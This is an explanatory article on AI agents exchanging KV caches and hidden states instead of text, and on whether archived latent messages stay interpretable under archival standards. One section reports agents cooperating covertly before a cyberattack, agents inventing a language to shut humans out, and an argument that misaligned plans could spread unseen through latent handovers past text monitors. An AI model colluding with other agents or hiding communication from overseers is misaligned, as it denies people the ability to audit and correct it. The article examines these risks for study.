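# Can latent states passed between AI models stay interpretable years after they are archived?

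## What models pass to each other instead of text

Latent communication is the exchange of internal numerical states between AI models in place of written messages. It is used in multi-agent systems, where several copies of a large language model, or several different models, divide up a task. For example, one makes a plan, another criticises it, and a third writes the code. These agents normally send each other text, which is slow but leaves a transcript. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen latent methods, observes that the transcript also serves as an audit log. Anyone who wants to know ten years later why the system acted as it did can read what the agents wrote.

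A log of internal states holds long lists of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced them, which may no longer exist when someone reads the log. Archivists working on digital preservation have faced a similar problem with files that only one discontinued program could open. How much of their work applies here depends on what one model passes to another, and the methods differ on this more than their shared name suggests.

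### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. When one processes the sentence "The pump failed at noon.", a program called the tokenizer first splits the text into about six tokens, counting the full stop. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the tokenizer replaces each with its token ID, which is its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up each ID in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. All later computation is arithmetic on vectors. An embedding has 1,024 numbers in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, and typically 4,096 or more in larger models.

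The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs a new one, called the hidden state of that position at that layer. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what each layer does. One part of each layer, called attention, lets a position draw on earlier ones. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. It compares the query at "failed" with the keys at "The", "pump" and "failed" itself, turns the comparisons into proportions, and mixes the values at those positions in those proportions. A few layers up, the hidden state at "failed" can reflect that the pump failed, as well as the word itself.

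A position can draw only on what came before it, so its keys and values stay the same however the text continues. The model stores them in the KV cache, which covers every position at every layer, so that later positions can use them. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) report in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* that the cache takes up 144 KiB per position in the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3. At that size, a 24-character sentence could fill more than 800 KiB.

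At the top of the stack the model takes the last-layer hidden state at the last position, *h*, and multiplies it by an output matrix, *W*<sub>out</sub>. That gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(*h* *W*<sub>out</sub>)

The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the new position through all the layers to get the next token. The model processes all positions of the input at once, a stage called prefill, and then produces new tokens one by one, a stage called decode.

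Sending a text message between agents takes a lot of decoding, and the receiver then has to prefill the result. Rossi and colleagues measured a median total of 73.2 seconds for three messages from Qwen3 8B, each reporting on long Wikipedia articles. Text also drops information. Liu estimates that choosing one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it has room for more than 40,000, including the alternatives the model nearly chose and how close they came. But a text message has many tokens, as Liu concedes, and the receiver can't necessarily use all the information a hidden state has room for. The measured gains from latent messages are nowhere near a thousandfold.

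### Handing over the KV cache

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, a 2025 conference paper by Ramesh and Li, describes an early method: pause one model partway through its computation, merge its intermediate vectors with another model's, and carry on. It reports a 27% improvement over text for less than a quarter of the computing. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, took text out of every stage but the last. Their system, LatentMAS, runs copies of a single model in different roles. In its sequential form a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a chain:

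1. The planner processes the question and its role instructions, which fills its KV cache in the ordinary way.
2. Where it would normally pick a token, it feeds its last-layer hidden state back in as the next input. This is a latent step. The planner takes up to 80 of them, and each adds a position to the cache.
3. The software copies out the whole cache, at every layer, for the prompt and the latent steps together.
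4. The critic places that cache in front of its own and takes latent steps in turn, with attention reaching back over everything the planner computed.
5. The handover repeats down the chain until the solver, which alone decodes an answer into words.

The hidden states fed back into the model come from the top of the stack and have different statistics from the embeddings that the bottom layer normally receives. Zou and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each hidden state *h* by a matrix, *W*<sub>a</sub>, which they compute once from the model's own input and output tables. The next input is then *h* *W*<sub>a</sub>. The correction raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tests. Nothing needs training, and the cache needs no conversion, because the sender and receiver are the same model.

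The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same agents exchanging text when they worked in a chain, and 4.6% more accurate in a hierarchy where specialists report to a summariser. Runs also finished about four times faster, which is a more convincing result than the accuracy gains. The paper's headline gain of 14.6% compares LatentMAS with one model working alone, so most of it comes from using several agents. In the paper's 24 comparisons with text for the chain, LatentMAS was more accurate in 18, tied in two and less accurate in four, with an average difference of about 1.5 percentage points. On the AIME competition sets, which have 30 problems each, a gain of 3.3 points is one more problem solved.

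Whole caches become unwieldy when the agents read long documents. Rossi and colleagues tested sending whole caches on FanOutQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles. Three senders read at least 40,000 tokens each, and with Qwen3 8B the combined caches left the receiver too little room to answer any of the questions. Their method, CacheBack, sends only the positions that matter to the receiver's question, which it selects by measuring the attention from the question to each position. Over 50 questions and four model families, it beat text from a model of the same size by 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points and ran 1.3 to 8 times faster. Those figures use the best-scoring compression setting for each family, so they somewhat overstate the method's advantage. They are still the largest gains over text among the methods described here, on a task where a short written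 summary is likely to omit something the receiver needs.

### Sending hidden states through an adapter

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that sends far less data per position. The sender writes a plan token by token, as usual. Interlat collects the last-layer hidden state behind each token, so a 200-token plan yields 200 vectors. An adapter, which is a small trained network, rescales the vectors and makes them usable for the receiver. The software then puts them into the receiver's input between two marker tokens, where token embeddings would normally go.

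The adapter is a trained module that maps the sender's states into a form the receiver can use. Without it, Interlat's receiver still produced fluent output but completed only about 4% of its tasks. The receiver needs training as well. Du and colleagues rewarded it for responding differently to the right message and to a message from another task, because without this reward it tended to ignore the vectors and use only the written task description. For roughly the first 2,000 training steps, it responded to both kinds of message in the same way, and then it learned to distinguish them quite suddenly.

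The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has 20 moves to finish a chore. With Qwen2.5-7B as receiver, the success rate on familiar tasks was 70.5% with latent messages and 64.3% when the sender passed its plan as text. On unfamiliar tasks, the rates were 65.4% and 62.4%. A single model trained on written-out plans, working without a partner, scored 67.1% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on unfamiliar ones, so latent messages improved on it by only half a point on unfamiliar tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Interlat scored 36.9%, compared with 34.4% for text and 38.4% for the single model, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest level.

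Du and colleagues also built a compressed version, which would leave a different kind of record in an archive. Its separately trained sender writes no plan. Instead, it takes latent steps by feeding its own hidden state back in, as LatentMAS does, and sends 8 to 128 of the resulting vectors. An 8-vector message took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to produce, compared with 9.2 seconds for a full-length message. With the trained sender, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 66.4%, still above the rate with text.

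### Translating one model's cache for another

A KV cache made by one model is generally useless to a different model without conversion. The models may differ in number of layers and vector size, and even where these match, training will have given the numbers different meanings. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a link between models to solve this problem. Both models prefill the same input, each making its own cache. The software matches up their tokens, since two tokenizers may split the same sentence differently, and pairs their layers starting from the top. For each layer, a small network called the fuser takes in both caches and computes a correction to add to the receiver's cache. A trained gate at each layer controls whether the correction is applied. Both language models stay frozen during training.

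With Qwen3-0.6B as receiver and three small senders, this method scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than text, averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks, and was 1.5 to 14 times faster. The 14-fold speedup comes from a sender that did not follow its instructions and wrote at excessive length, which slowed the text baseline. These models are tiny by 2026 standards and their scores are low. On one general-knowledge test, the score rose from 41.0% to 42.9%.

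Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have read the same text, which leaves them less new information to exchange. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a translator named XKV. Each model holds half the evidence for a question, and XKV builds a compact memory from both models' caches and uses it to correct the receiver's cache. Across 45 combinations of model pair and dataset, XKV averaged a score of 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text, and ran 6.8 times faster. Text still scored higher on one of the five datasets.

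Links of this kind work only in narrow settings. *kvloom*, the first public implementation of XKV, has 30 translators with 1 to 10 million weights each, and each translator works for only one sender, one receiver and one dataset. At NVIDIA, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, a linear map between models of different sizes from one family.

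### Positions with a token and positions without

Some positions in a latent message correspond to a token that the sender processed or produced, and a log can record which one. Other positions are latent steps, which have no token because their input is the vector output by the previous step. Rossi and colleagues describe such a position as existing only as a continuous vector. Methods differ in how they mix the two kinds of position.

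| Method | What the receiver gets | Is there a token behind each position? |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The sender's whole KV cache | Yes for the prompt, no for the latent steps |
| CacheBack | Selected positions from the sender's sequence | Yes for source text, no for latent steps |
| Interlat, full length | One hidden state per token of a written plan | Yes |
| Interlat, compressed | 8 to 128 hidden states | No |
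| Cache-to-Cache and XKV | Its own cache, corrected by a link | Yes |

When a state corresponds to a token, an archive can store the token's text beside it. The text doesn't capture everything in the vector, but it gives a later reader a starting point, and anyone who still has the model can recompute the state from the text. A latent step has no text, so a later investigator must either have the stored vectors or rerun the sender from the beginning. For example, CacheBack can shrink its messages by sending source positions as bare token IDs, but it has to send latent steps as vectors.

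In LatentMAS, most of the cache may well have tokens behind it, since a prompt can easily exceed 80 tokens. But the planner's prompt consists of the question and its instructions, which the operator already has on file. Whatever the planner worked out is in the latent steps, which have no tokens behind them.

### How far the practice has spread

In late 2026, working agents still communicated mostly in text. The XKV paper (August) says that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively in natural language, and Rossi and colleagues (September) call text the dominant form. Research is well ahead of deployment, and newer projects such as *SkillMem* (2026) already build on LatentMAS. The statement in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) that multi-agent systems "now pass KV caches instead of text" is best read as describing research systems.

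The newest evidence comes from November. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that production systems already move KV caches between machines, requests and tiers of storage, and that there are first signs of cross-model translation as a hosted service. Liu's survey distinguishes messages that one agent sends to help another from cache reuse, which only saves a model from processing the same context twice. The production systems Baser and colleagues describe are reusing caches, but the machinery and the commercial motive are much the same in both cases. Heo and colleagues point out that production deployments often switch between larger and smaller models, sometimes in mid-conversation, and that every switch makes the new model prefill the whole context again.

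Du and colleagues note that their method needs a model's hidden states, which closed models behind a paid interface do not expose. So outside customers cannot use the method with those models. The company that runs a closed model could use it, and outsiders would have no easy way to tell.

### Why anyone would keep the messages

Liu describes the field as settling on text for final answers and anything a person has to check, and latent messages for the intermediate traffic between agents. Investigators need that intermediate traffic to reconstruct what happened in an accident. In August 2026, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before their July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If those agents had sent each other KV caches and nobody had kept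 them, investigators would have had no messages to examine.

Liability is a second reason. Baser and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2028 more than 60% of multi-agent systems will combine agents from different vendors. If such a system does damage, each vendor has an interest in showing that the error came from another vendor's agent, and that argument depends on what a message contained. These disputes can easily continue after the models involved are retired.

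Safety reviewers may also find latent messages hard to inspect with moderation tools built for text, as *LatBridge* (2026) warns. Du and colleagues admit that their own latent messages complicate debugging, monitoring and failure analysis. Storing the messages lets reviewers inspect them later if better tools are developed, but it also raises privacy concerns. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches without explicit text could improve privacy, whereas *LatBridge* cautions against relying on this because the states may encode information about users. An archive of latent messages may therefore contain personal data that nobody can easily check or redact.

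Text logs are an imperfect standard of comparison. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports on an experiment in which eight models spent 16 days together in simulated worlds and developed their own language. In some worlds, up to half of the messages were indecipherable. Even so, an analyst can study strange text without having the model that wrote it.

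The most worrying reason to keep records is that a harmful plan could pass from agent to agent without ever being put into words. *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, a forum post prompted by LatentMAS, argues that when agents talk in text, a model that has formed a plan against human interests must either write it down or hide it in innocent-looking prose. With a latent handover it need do neither, and the next agent inherits the plan with the rest of the cache. The post predicts that leading companies will adopt the technique almost regardless of safety if the gains are as large as the LatentMAS paper claims. The claimed accuracy gains are doubtful, but the speed gains are more plausible. The post cites no case of such a plan spreading, and its author knows of no study of how latent states behave over very long chains of agents. Liu's survey raises a more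 mundane version of the concern, that stale or tampered states can affect an agent's later turns "without a readable trace". In a system like LatentMAS, the transcript contains only the last agent's answer, so anyone who suspected either problem would also have to examine the stored states.

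## What it means for an archived state to stay interpretable

Archivists have an international standard for judging whether old data is still usable. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), prepared by the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), is the third edition of the reference model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS). An OAIS is an organisation, with its staff, machines and policies, that has agreed to preserve information for a particular group of people over the "Long Term". The "Long Term" is any period long enough for changes in technology, or in what those people know, to become a concern. For language models, it could easily be two or three years.

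### How the standard defines "understandable"

In OAIS, a digital data object is only a set of bit sequences. To get information out of it, a reader needs representation information, which connects the bits to meaningful concepts. The public draft of the third edition, from CCSDS (2020), gives the example of a file of map coordinates. A reader has to know which character code the file uses, where each number starts and stops, which numbers are latitudes, and that the unit is degrees. CCSDS separates information about structure from information about meaning, and has a third category for things like software and algorithms. Most of the representation information a hidden state needs is in that third category, since the numbers get their meaning from a model's weights.

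Representation information, such as a format manual, is itself data, so users may need more representation information to read it. This chain ends at what the users already know, which OAIS calls their knowledge base. How much an archive must keep therefore depends on its users. OAIS calls them the designated community, and the archive has to choose them explicitly. For latent messages, they would probably be accident investigators, court-appointed experts and safety researchers. An archive could assume they know linear algebra, but it would be riskier to assume that in 2036 they will all know how a 2026 transformer worked. CCSDS expects archives to add explanations as a community's knowledge changes.

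Information is "independently understandable" if the designated community can understand it "without having to resort to special resources not widely available, including named individuals". A year of weather measurements does not meet this standard if only the scientists who collected them know what the columns mean, and neither does a folder of KV caches that only the engineer who built the system can load.

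This was hard to check under the previous edition, in which CCSDS (2012) asked only that users be able to interpret, understand and use the information. The third edition adds preservation objectives, specific things that users should be able to do with an archived item. Giaretta, Garrett and colleagues (2019) explain in *OAIS Version 3 Draft Updates* that usability had always been central to the model but needed to be clearer and more testable. One of the standard's examples is the ability to process a dataset and get the expected results, which an archive can check against results generated when the data came in. The archive therefore has to create these results while the original system still runs. A companion standard for auditing archives, also from ISO (2025), now mentions preservation objectives.

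Under these rules, an archive that promises a latent message will stay interpretable must also name something a person will be able to do with the message and explain how to check whether it worked.

### What there is to preserve

In a paper for *The State of Digital Preservation* (2002), a conference volume from the Council on Library and Information Resources, Kenneth Thibodeau described every digital object as three objects at once. The physical object is a pattern of marks on a medium, such as a magnetic disk. The logical object is a unit that software can recognise and process, such as a word-processor file. The conceptual object is what people deal with in the world, such as a contract, map or photograph. Thibodeau's paper existed as a Word file and a PDF. Their bytes differed substantially, but both printed the same document.

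Keeping a file doesn't necessarily preserve its contents. Thibodeau argues that a photograph has not survived if its file is intact but nobody can decompress it. The only way to prove that an object has been preserved is to reproduce it in a form that a person or a computer system can use.

At the physical level, a latent message is a pattern of charges in a storage chip, and at the logical level it is an array of numbers with a certain type and shape. The conceptual level is harder to identify. Thibodeau allowed for conceptual objects that only a computer application recognises. When someone withdraws cash from a machine, the machine sends the bank's account system a message that no human reads. But people can list what is in that message (the account, the amount, the date and the time) because engineers specified the format in advance. Nobody writes such a specification for a latent message.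 Training adjusts the models until the receiver does better with the message than without it.

The conceptual object could then be either the effect the message had on the receiver or whatever a person could learn from the message. Thibodeau describes a similar choice with medical scans. A hospital can keep only the image a doctor based a diagnosis on, or the full scan data and the technology for making new images from it. Accident investigators would want the equivalent of both for a latent message.

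### Five tests for a hidden-state record

The word "interpretable" covers at least five different abilities. Each can serve as a preservation objective, with its own check.

| Test | How an archive could check it |
|---|---|
| 1. The bits are intact | Recompute the file's hash and compare it with the one stored on arrival |
| 2. The file can be parsed | Load it and get the right number of vectors, of the right length, with known sample values |
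| 3. The receiver can be replayed with the same effect | Run the archived receiver on the message and its original prompt, and compare the output with a saved original |
| 4. A tool can describe the state correctly | Run the tool on states whose content the archive already knows, and count its errors |
| 5. The state's causal role in the decision is known | Remove or alter the state during replay, and see whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts |

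A record can pass any of the first four and fail the next.

An archived file can be intact but unreadable, because a matching hash doesn't show how to interpret the bytes. For example, a 65,536-byte file of two-byte numbers could hold 8 vectors of 4,096 numbers or 32 vectors of 1,024. The value of each number also depends on the format. The bit pattern 0011111110000000 is 1.0 in bfloat16, which AI developers commonly use, and 1.875 in the older float16 format.

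Suppose the archive documented the format, but the company has since retrained the receiver and kept only the new version. The vectors still have the right length, so the software loads them without an error, and the model writes sensible prose. Interlat's receiver behaved like this without its adapter, writing fluently while failing nearly all its tasks. A replay that runs without errors therefore proves very little unless the archive also has a record of what the receiver originally did. How closely the replay must match that record depends on the dispute. Reproducing the same choice may be enough to settle which of two suppliers an agent chose, but settling how narrowly it chose also requires the original token probabilities.

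A state written in a private code can replay perfectly and still be unreadable, which means it passes the third test but fails the fourth. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to such a code, designed to let a customer run a language model on someone else's server without revealing the text. The customer's computer turns the words into embeddings, scrambles each one with a secret matrix, and sends the result. The server's weights are scrambled to match, so it computes correctly on vectors it can't decode, and the customer unscrambles what comes back. In tests with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who compared unscrambled vectors with the public embedding table had the right token among its top ten guesses more than 35% of the time. Scrambling cut that to at most 1.3%.

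Archivists who inherited everything on that server could replay the computation perfectly and still learn almost nothing about the text. The scheme isn't cryptographic, though, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that someone who knows some of the original text might mount stronger attacks. Archivists with the complete model could do more. They could run sentences of their own choosing, collect the resulting states, and use these pairs to train a tool such as a verbalizer (a model that turns another model's hidden states into text) or a probe (a small classifier that detects one property in them). But a tool trained on sentences might not work on latent steps, which may not resemble anything a sentence produces.

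An accurate description of a message does not show whether the message affected the agent that received it. Suppose a tool correctly reports that a planner's message contained the fact that supplier A was cheaper, and the final agent chose supplier A. The agent may have done so because of a delivery date in its own prompt, without using the message at all. Early in training, Interlat's receiver did not use its messages, so even a perfect description of one would have explained nothing about what the receiver did. To establish that a message had a causal role, someone has to change it and observe the result.

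The tests don't strictly build on one another. A description tool could keep working after the receiver is lost, so a state can pass the fourth test but fail the third. The fifth test nearly always depends on the third because its experiments require running the receiver again, unless someone did them at the time and saved the results.

An audit needs the fourth and fifth tests as well as the third. CCSDS allows a knowledge base to belong to a person "or their proxy system", and one could argue that an archived receiver is such a proxy because it takes in the message and acts on it. On that reading, the message is still understood even if the archive stops at the third test. That would be enough for an engineer who wants to reproduce a fault, but an investigator would get the same decision again without learning the reason for it.

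### A folder of vectors with no model

An investigator in 2036 might find 80 vectors from a planner's latent steps. The hashes match, and a text file gives the date and number format and identifies the vectors as last-layer hidden states with 4,096 numbers each. The company has closed and the weights are gone. The archive passes the first two tests, but even a very clever analyst, or a much better AI, may be unable to work out the rest from the numbers.

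There is a mathematical reason to doubt this. Take a model whose hidden states have only two numbers, and suppose the current state is *h* = (3, 4). The model scores a possible next token by multiplying the state, number by number, with a stored vector *u* = (1, 0) and adding up:

3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3

Now turn everything by 90 degrees. The state becomes (−4, 3) and the scoring vector becomes (0, 1):

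−4 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3

The score is the same, so the model picks the same tokens as before, but the stored state has changed from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Someone who had learned that a large first number meant "the pump has failed" would now conclude the opposite.

The same thing works for any angle and any number of dimensions. An orthogonal matrix *Q* is one that turns or mirrors vectors without stretching them, and multiplying it by its transpose *Q*<sup>T</sup> gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If *h* is a row and *u* a column, then

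(*h* *Q*)(*Q*<sup>T</sup> *u*) = *h* *u*

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a whole transformer has this freedom. They were looking for a way to shrink models, and the proof follows a vector up the stack:

1. Multiply the embedding table by *Q*, so that every vector enters the stack already turned.
2. Between its main parts the model normalizes each vector, which in the simplest version means dividing it by its length. Turning a vector doesn't change its length, so the result is the old normalized vector, turned.
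3. Multiply the matrices that read from the hidden state by *Q*<sup>T</sup>. This undoes the turn, so attention and the other complicated operations receive the same numbers as before.
4. Multiply the matrices that write back to the hidden state by *Q*. Their results come out turned, and the model adds them to a vector that is turned in the same way.
5. Multiply the final output matrix by *Q*<sup>T</sup>, which undoes the turn just before the model scores the tokens.

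The new model gives the same answers as the old one, apart from tiny rounding differences on real hardware, but in general every number in every hidden state is different.

From a single vector, the investigator can learn only its length. Suppose the folder holds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. For any other state of length 5, there is a rotated copy of the model that stores that state as (3, 4). In the first model, states of length 5 give token scores anywhere from −5 to 5, so the stored numbers are compatible with a score strongly for that token, strongly against it, or anywhere in between.

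An investigator who also had the model's old text output still couldn't determine the orientation of the archived states. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a study of how much outsiders can learn about a model by querying it, includes a proof that outputs can't distinguish a model from copies whose internal states have been rotated. The investigator would need either the weights or some stored states paired with the text that produced them.

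### Limits of the rotation argument

Besides dividing by length, normalization in many models multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which breaks the symmetry. With factors of 2 and 1, the state (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), and a quarter turn then gives (−4, 6). Turning first gives (−4, 3), which the factors change to (−8, 3). *QuaRot* (2024) describes how to fix this by moving the factors into the neighbouring weight matrices before turning anything. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary turn no longer works. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by first rewriting the model in an equivalent form without LayerNorm.

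The proof also concerns hidden states, not the KV cache. Step 3 undoes the turn before the model computes its keys and values, so they don't change. A system like Interlat, which sends hidden states, would produce different messages after the change, while the caches in LatentMAS would be largely unaffected, provided its operators adjusted the feedback step to match. But caches can be changed in a similar way. Yukhimchuk and colleagues apply the same turn to a layer's queries and keys, which leaves every comparison between them unchanged, and they turn the values by another matrix that the next step undoes. Position encoding limits which turns can be used for keys, because Llama and many other models mark word order by rotating pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the position, and only some turns are compatible with that.

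Rotating the states preserves their lengths and the distances and angles between them. If a second state in the two-number model is (4, 3), it lies √2 away from (3, 4). After the 90-degree turn, the two states are (−3, 4) and (−4, 3), still √2 apart. So the investigator in 2036 could tell that two of the 80 vectors were nearly identical, or that the planner's states changed abruptly after step 30. Yukhimchuk and colleagues list repeated-token patterns among the things their scrambling leaves visible, and they note that lengths alone may reveal some tokens. Any attempt to translate the states without the original model would naturally start from this geometry, but on its own it shows only how the states relate to each other, not what they mean.

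Models with rotated weights are in ordinary use. *QuaRot* rotates models so that they can run on four-bit numbers, and *TopK-Guided* (2026), a paper on faster inference, reports that all its experiments used rotated weights. Two companies could serve a model under the same name and give customers the same answers, but log different hidden states. A record that gives only the model's name doesn't identify the coordinate system its vectors use.

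A hidden state is still readable if the exact weights survive, because the weights fix the orientation. If the missing model was public, the investigator might be able to identify it by downloading the likely candidates, running the planner's original prompt through each, and checking which one reproduces the vectors.

### The objection that text also needs a reader

Text arguably has the same problem. Readers have to know the language, and some ancient scripts remain undeciphered because nobody alive does. CCSDS notes that a reader who doesn't know English needs a dictionary and a grammar, which are representation information just as a file format is. Even a reader who knows English can miss much of what a manuscript means if nobody recorded why its author wrote it. An investigator might also be unable to read a log in the improvised language that Fernández de Lis describes.

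No record interprets itself, but an English log is more likely to stay interpretable than a latent message. Hundreds of millions of people know English for reasons unrelated to any archive. Losing one dictionary does no harm, and a dictionary compiled for other purposes works on an agent's log from 2026. The information needed to decode a latent message may exist only in one set of weights on one company's servers. Another model's weights can't replace them, and a copy with a rotated latent space works only if someone knows the rotation.

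The chain of representation information for text ends in something a person knows, while the chain for a hidden state ends in several billion more numbers that nobody can read and that are useful only when a machine runs them. CCSDS advises against depending on software in this way because working software is harder to preserve than documents and can stop functioning after small changes in its environment, perhaps without anyone noticing unless the archive tests it regularly. It recommends writing down what the data means in a form people can read, but nobody yet knows how to do that in full for a latent message.

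How hard an archived state is to interpret depends on the model that produced it. Thousands of people may have a copy of a popular open model, so they have the code its hidden states are written in, even if few of them understand it. States from a closed model, or from a link trained for a single pair of agents, are much closer to an undeciphered script because few people have the model or link that produced them.

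### Whether a rack of accelerators is a "special resource"

If a record can be used only by running a large model, its users need suitable hardware. "Independently understandable" excludes reliance on special resources that are not widely available, but the examples CCSDS gives are people, either named individuals or the experts who produced the information. The draft definition doesn't mention hardware, so an archive has to judge whether its own designated community can get the machines.

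General computing power probably doesn't count as a special resource. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single high-end graphics card. A much larger model may need a rack of accelerators, but a court-appointed expert can rent one, and the same amount of computing will probably cost less in ten years. But if replay gives the right result only on one discontinued chip with its original drivers, that chip is a special resource by any reasonable reading, and it becomes harder to find every year.

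An archive could also own the machines used for replay. OAIS defines an archive as including its hardware, so users who can run a replay on the archive's machines don't have to find their own. The archive then has to keep those machines running or show that newer ones give the same results.

A developer could comply more easily by defining the designated community narrowly. If it named only its own interpretability team, which has the hardware, the weights and access to the people who built the system, every record would pass. The standard leaves the choice to the archive, although CCSDS says that funders and other stakeholders may have a say. It also recommends considering a broad definition from the start, because explanations become harder to obtain later. For an audit, the community has to include people outside the company.

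Those people can rent accelerators from many suppliers, but they can get a closed model's weights only from its developer. Relying on the developer is very close to relying on named individuals, which the definition rules out, and in a lawsuit over an accident the developer may well be the defendant.

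## What has to be kept with the state

Replaying a latent message requires both the model's weights and the message. An archive can store the message's tensors, which are the arrays of numbers that one agent sent to another. It can instead store the sender's inputs and rerun the sender when someone asks for the message, or it can keep both the tensors and the inputs.

Developers of text agents already have to choose between storing a model's responses and regenerating them. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that can replay an agent's whole run from its log, without assuming that the model would give the same answer twice. It stores each response under a hash of the complete request, including the messages, model name and tool definitions. A replay looks up the stored response instead of calling the model. Storing responses takes very little space when each is a few kilobytes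 of text.

### How much space each option takes

Consider a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers. Each layer has 8 KV heads, which are parallel parts of the attention computation that each store one key and one value per position. Keys and values are 128 numbers long, and each number takes up two bytes:

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per position

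A message of 10,000 positions is then about 3.3 GB. The token IDs for those positions take about 40 kB, at four bytes each.

Storing every cache would be impractical for a large service. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites a figure of roughly 2 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models. At 327,680 bytes per token, the caches would fill about 655 petabytes a day, while the token IDs would need 8 terabytes. Cankaya calls storing all of a model's intermediate tensors infeasible and proposes keeping a hash of one tensor from deep in the computation. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that a recomputed state is right, but not to recover a state that nobody can recompute.

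For a single accident, however, the model's weights take up much more space than the stored tensors. The weights are 140 GB, as much as about 427,000 cached positions or 43 messages of 10,000 positions each. An archive needs the weights whichever option it chooses, because replaying the receiver on a stored message also requires them, so deleting a few gigabytes of tensors to save space would make little sense. But an operator with a thousand such messages a day would add 3.3 terabytes daily, and the weights would soon be a small part of the total.

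Messages in a chain of agents also overlap, because each agent passes on what it inherited together with its own cache, as in LatentMAS and the similar system in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). If three agents add 2,000 positions each, complete copies of their messages hold 12,000 positions in total, while an archive that stores only what each agent added needs 6,000. But recomputing the third message means rerunning all three agents in order, and any error in the first agent's cache affects the other two.

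### Why latent steps are riskier to recompute

When a model writes text, choosing a token discards small errors. Suppose "pump" has a score of 9.0 and the runner-up has 7.0. A rounding error that lowers the first score to 8.99 doesn't change the choice, so the next position starts from the same entry in the embedding table as it would have without the error. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) calls this a "discretization-reset". A latent step has no reset, because the model's output vector becomes its next input with the error still in it.

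They also derive how fast the error can grow. Let *s* be the average squared error that each step adds, and let *L* be the largest factor by which a step can stretch an error that is already there. After *M* steps the expected squared error is

*s* × (1 − *L*<sup>2*M*</sup>) / (1 − *L*<sup>2</sup>)

Over 80 latent steps, the most that LatentMAS takes per agent, the final error depends heavily on *L*. It is typically about 2.3 times a single step's error if *L* is 0.9, about 9 times if *L* is 1 (because the squared errors add up), and about 4,500 times if *L* is 1.1.

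The formula is an upper limit, though the paper presents it as exact. An actual step may stretch an error by less than the full factor. The theorem also treats each new error as independent and random, but rounding errors repeat exactly when the same software reruns on the same hardware, so the recomputed states match. They may differ if something about the runtime has changed.

*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) reports some experimental evidence that points the same way. Researchers added artificial noise to models that reason in sentence-sized vectors. The models were more robust to the noise when they decoded each vector into language and encoded it again than when they used vectors throughout. Accuracy fell faster on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where small numerical errors matter more. Because the noise was synthetic, these tests don't show how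 much damage ordinary rounding would do.

Recomputed text can also differ from the original. If two tokens nearly tie, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may be different. Models trained to reason at length seem to have this problem more often. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared outputs across number formats and found exact agreement 10 to 15 percentage points lower for these models than for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Keeping the original token IDs in the archive avoids the problem, because they can be fed to the model one by one, regardless of what it would now choose. Cankaya used this technique, called teacher forcing, to compare different machines on identical text.

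The archive can protect latent steps in the same way by storing the vector that the model took as input at each step. With hidden states of 8,192 numbers, the vectors for 80 steps take up about 1.3 MB, compared with 26 MB for the corresponding cache entries. The archive can then rebuild the cache from the token IDs and these vectors, and no error passes from one step's output into the next step's input. Rounding may still make the rebuilt cache differ slightly from the original.

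This is probably the best default for routine traffic. For a run that ends in an accident or a complaint, the archive should also have the complete tensors, since they are what the receiver used. Operators can't know in advance which runs those will be, so they would have to keep all the tensors for a while and delete most of them later.

### Weights, number formats and links

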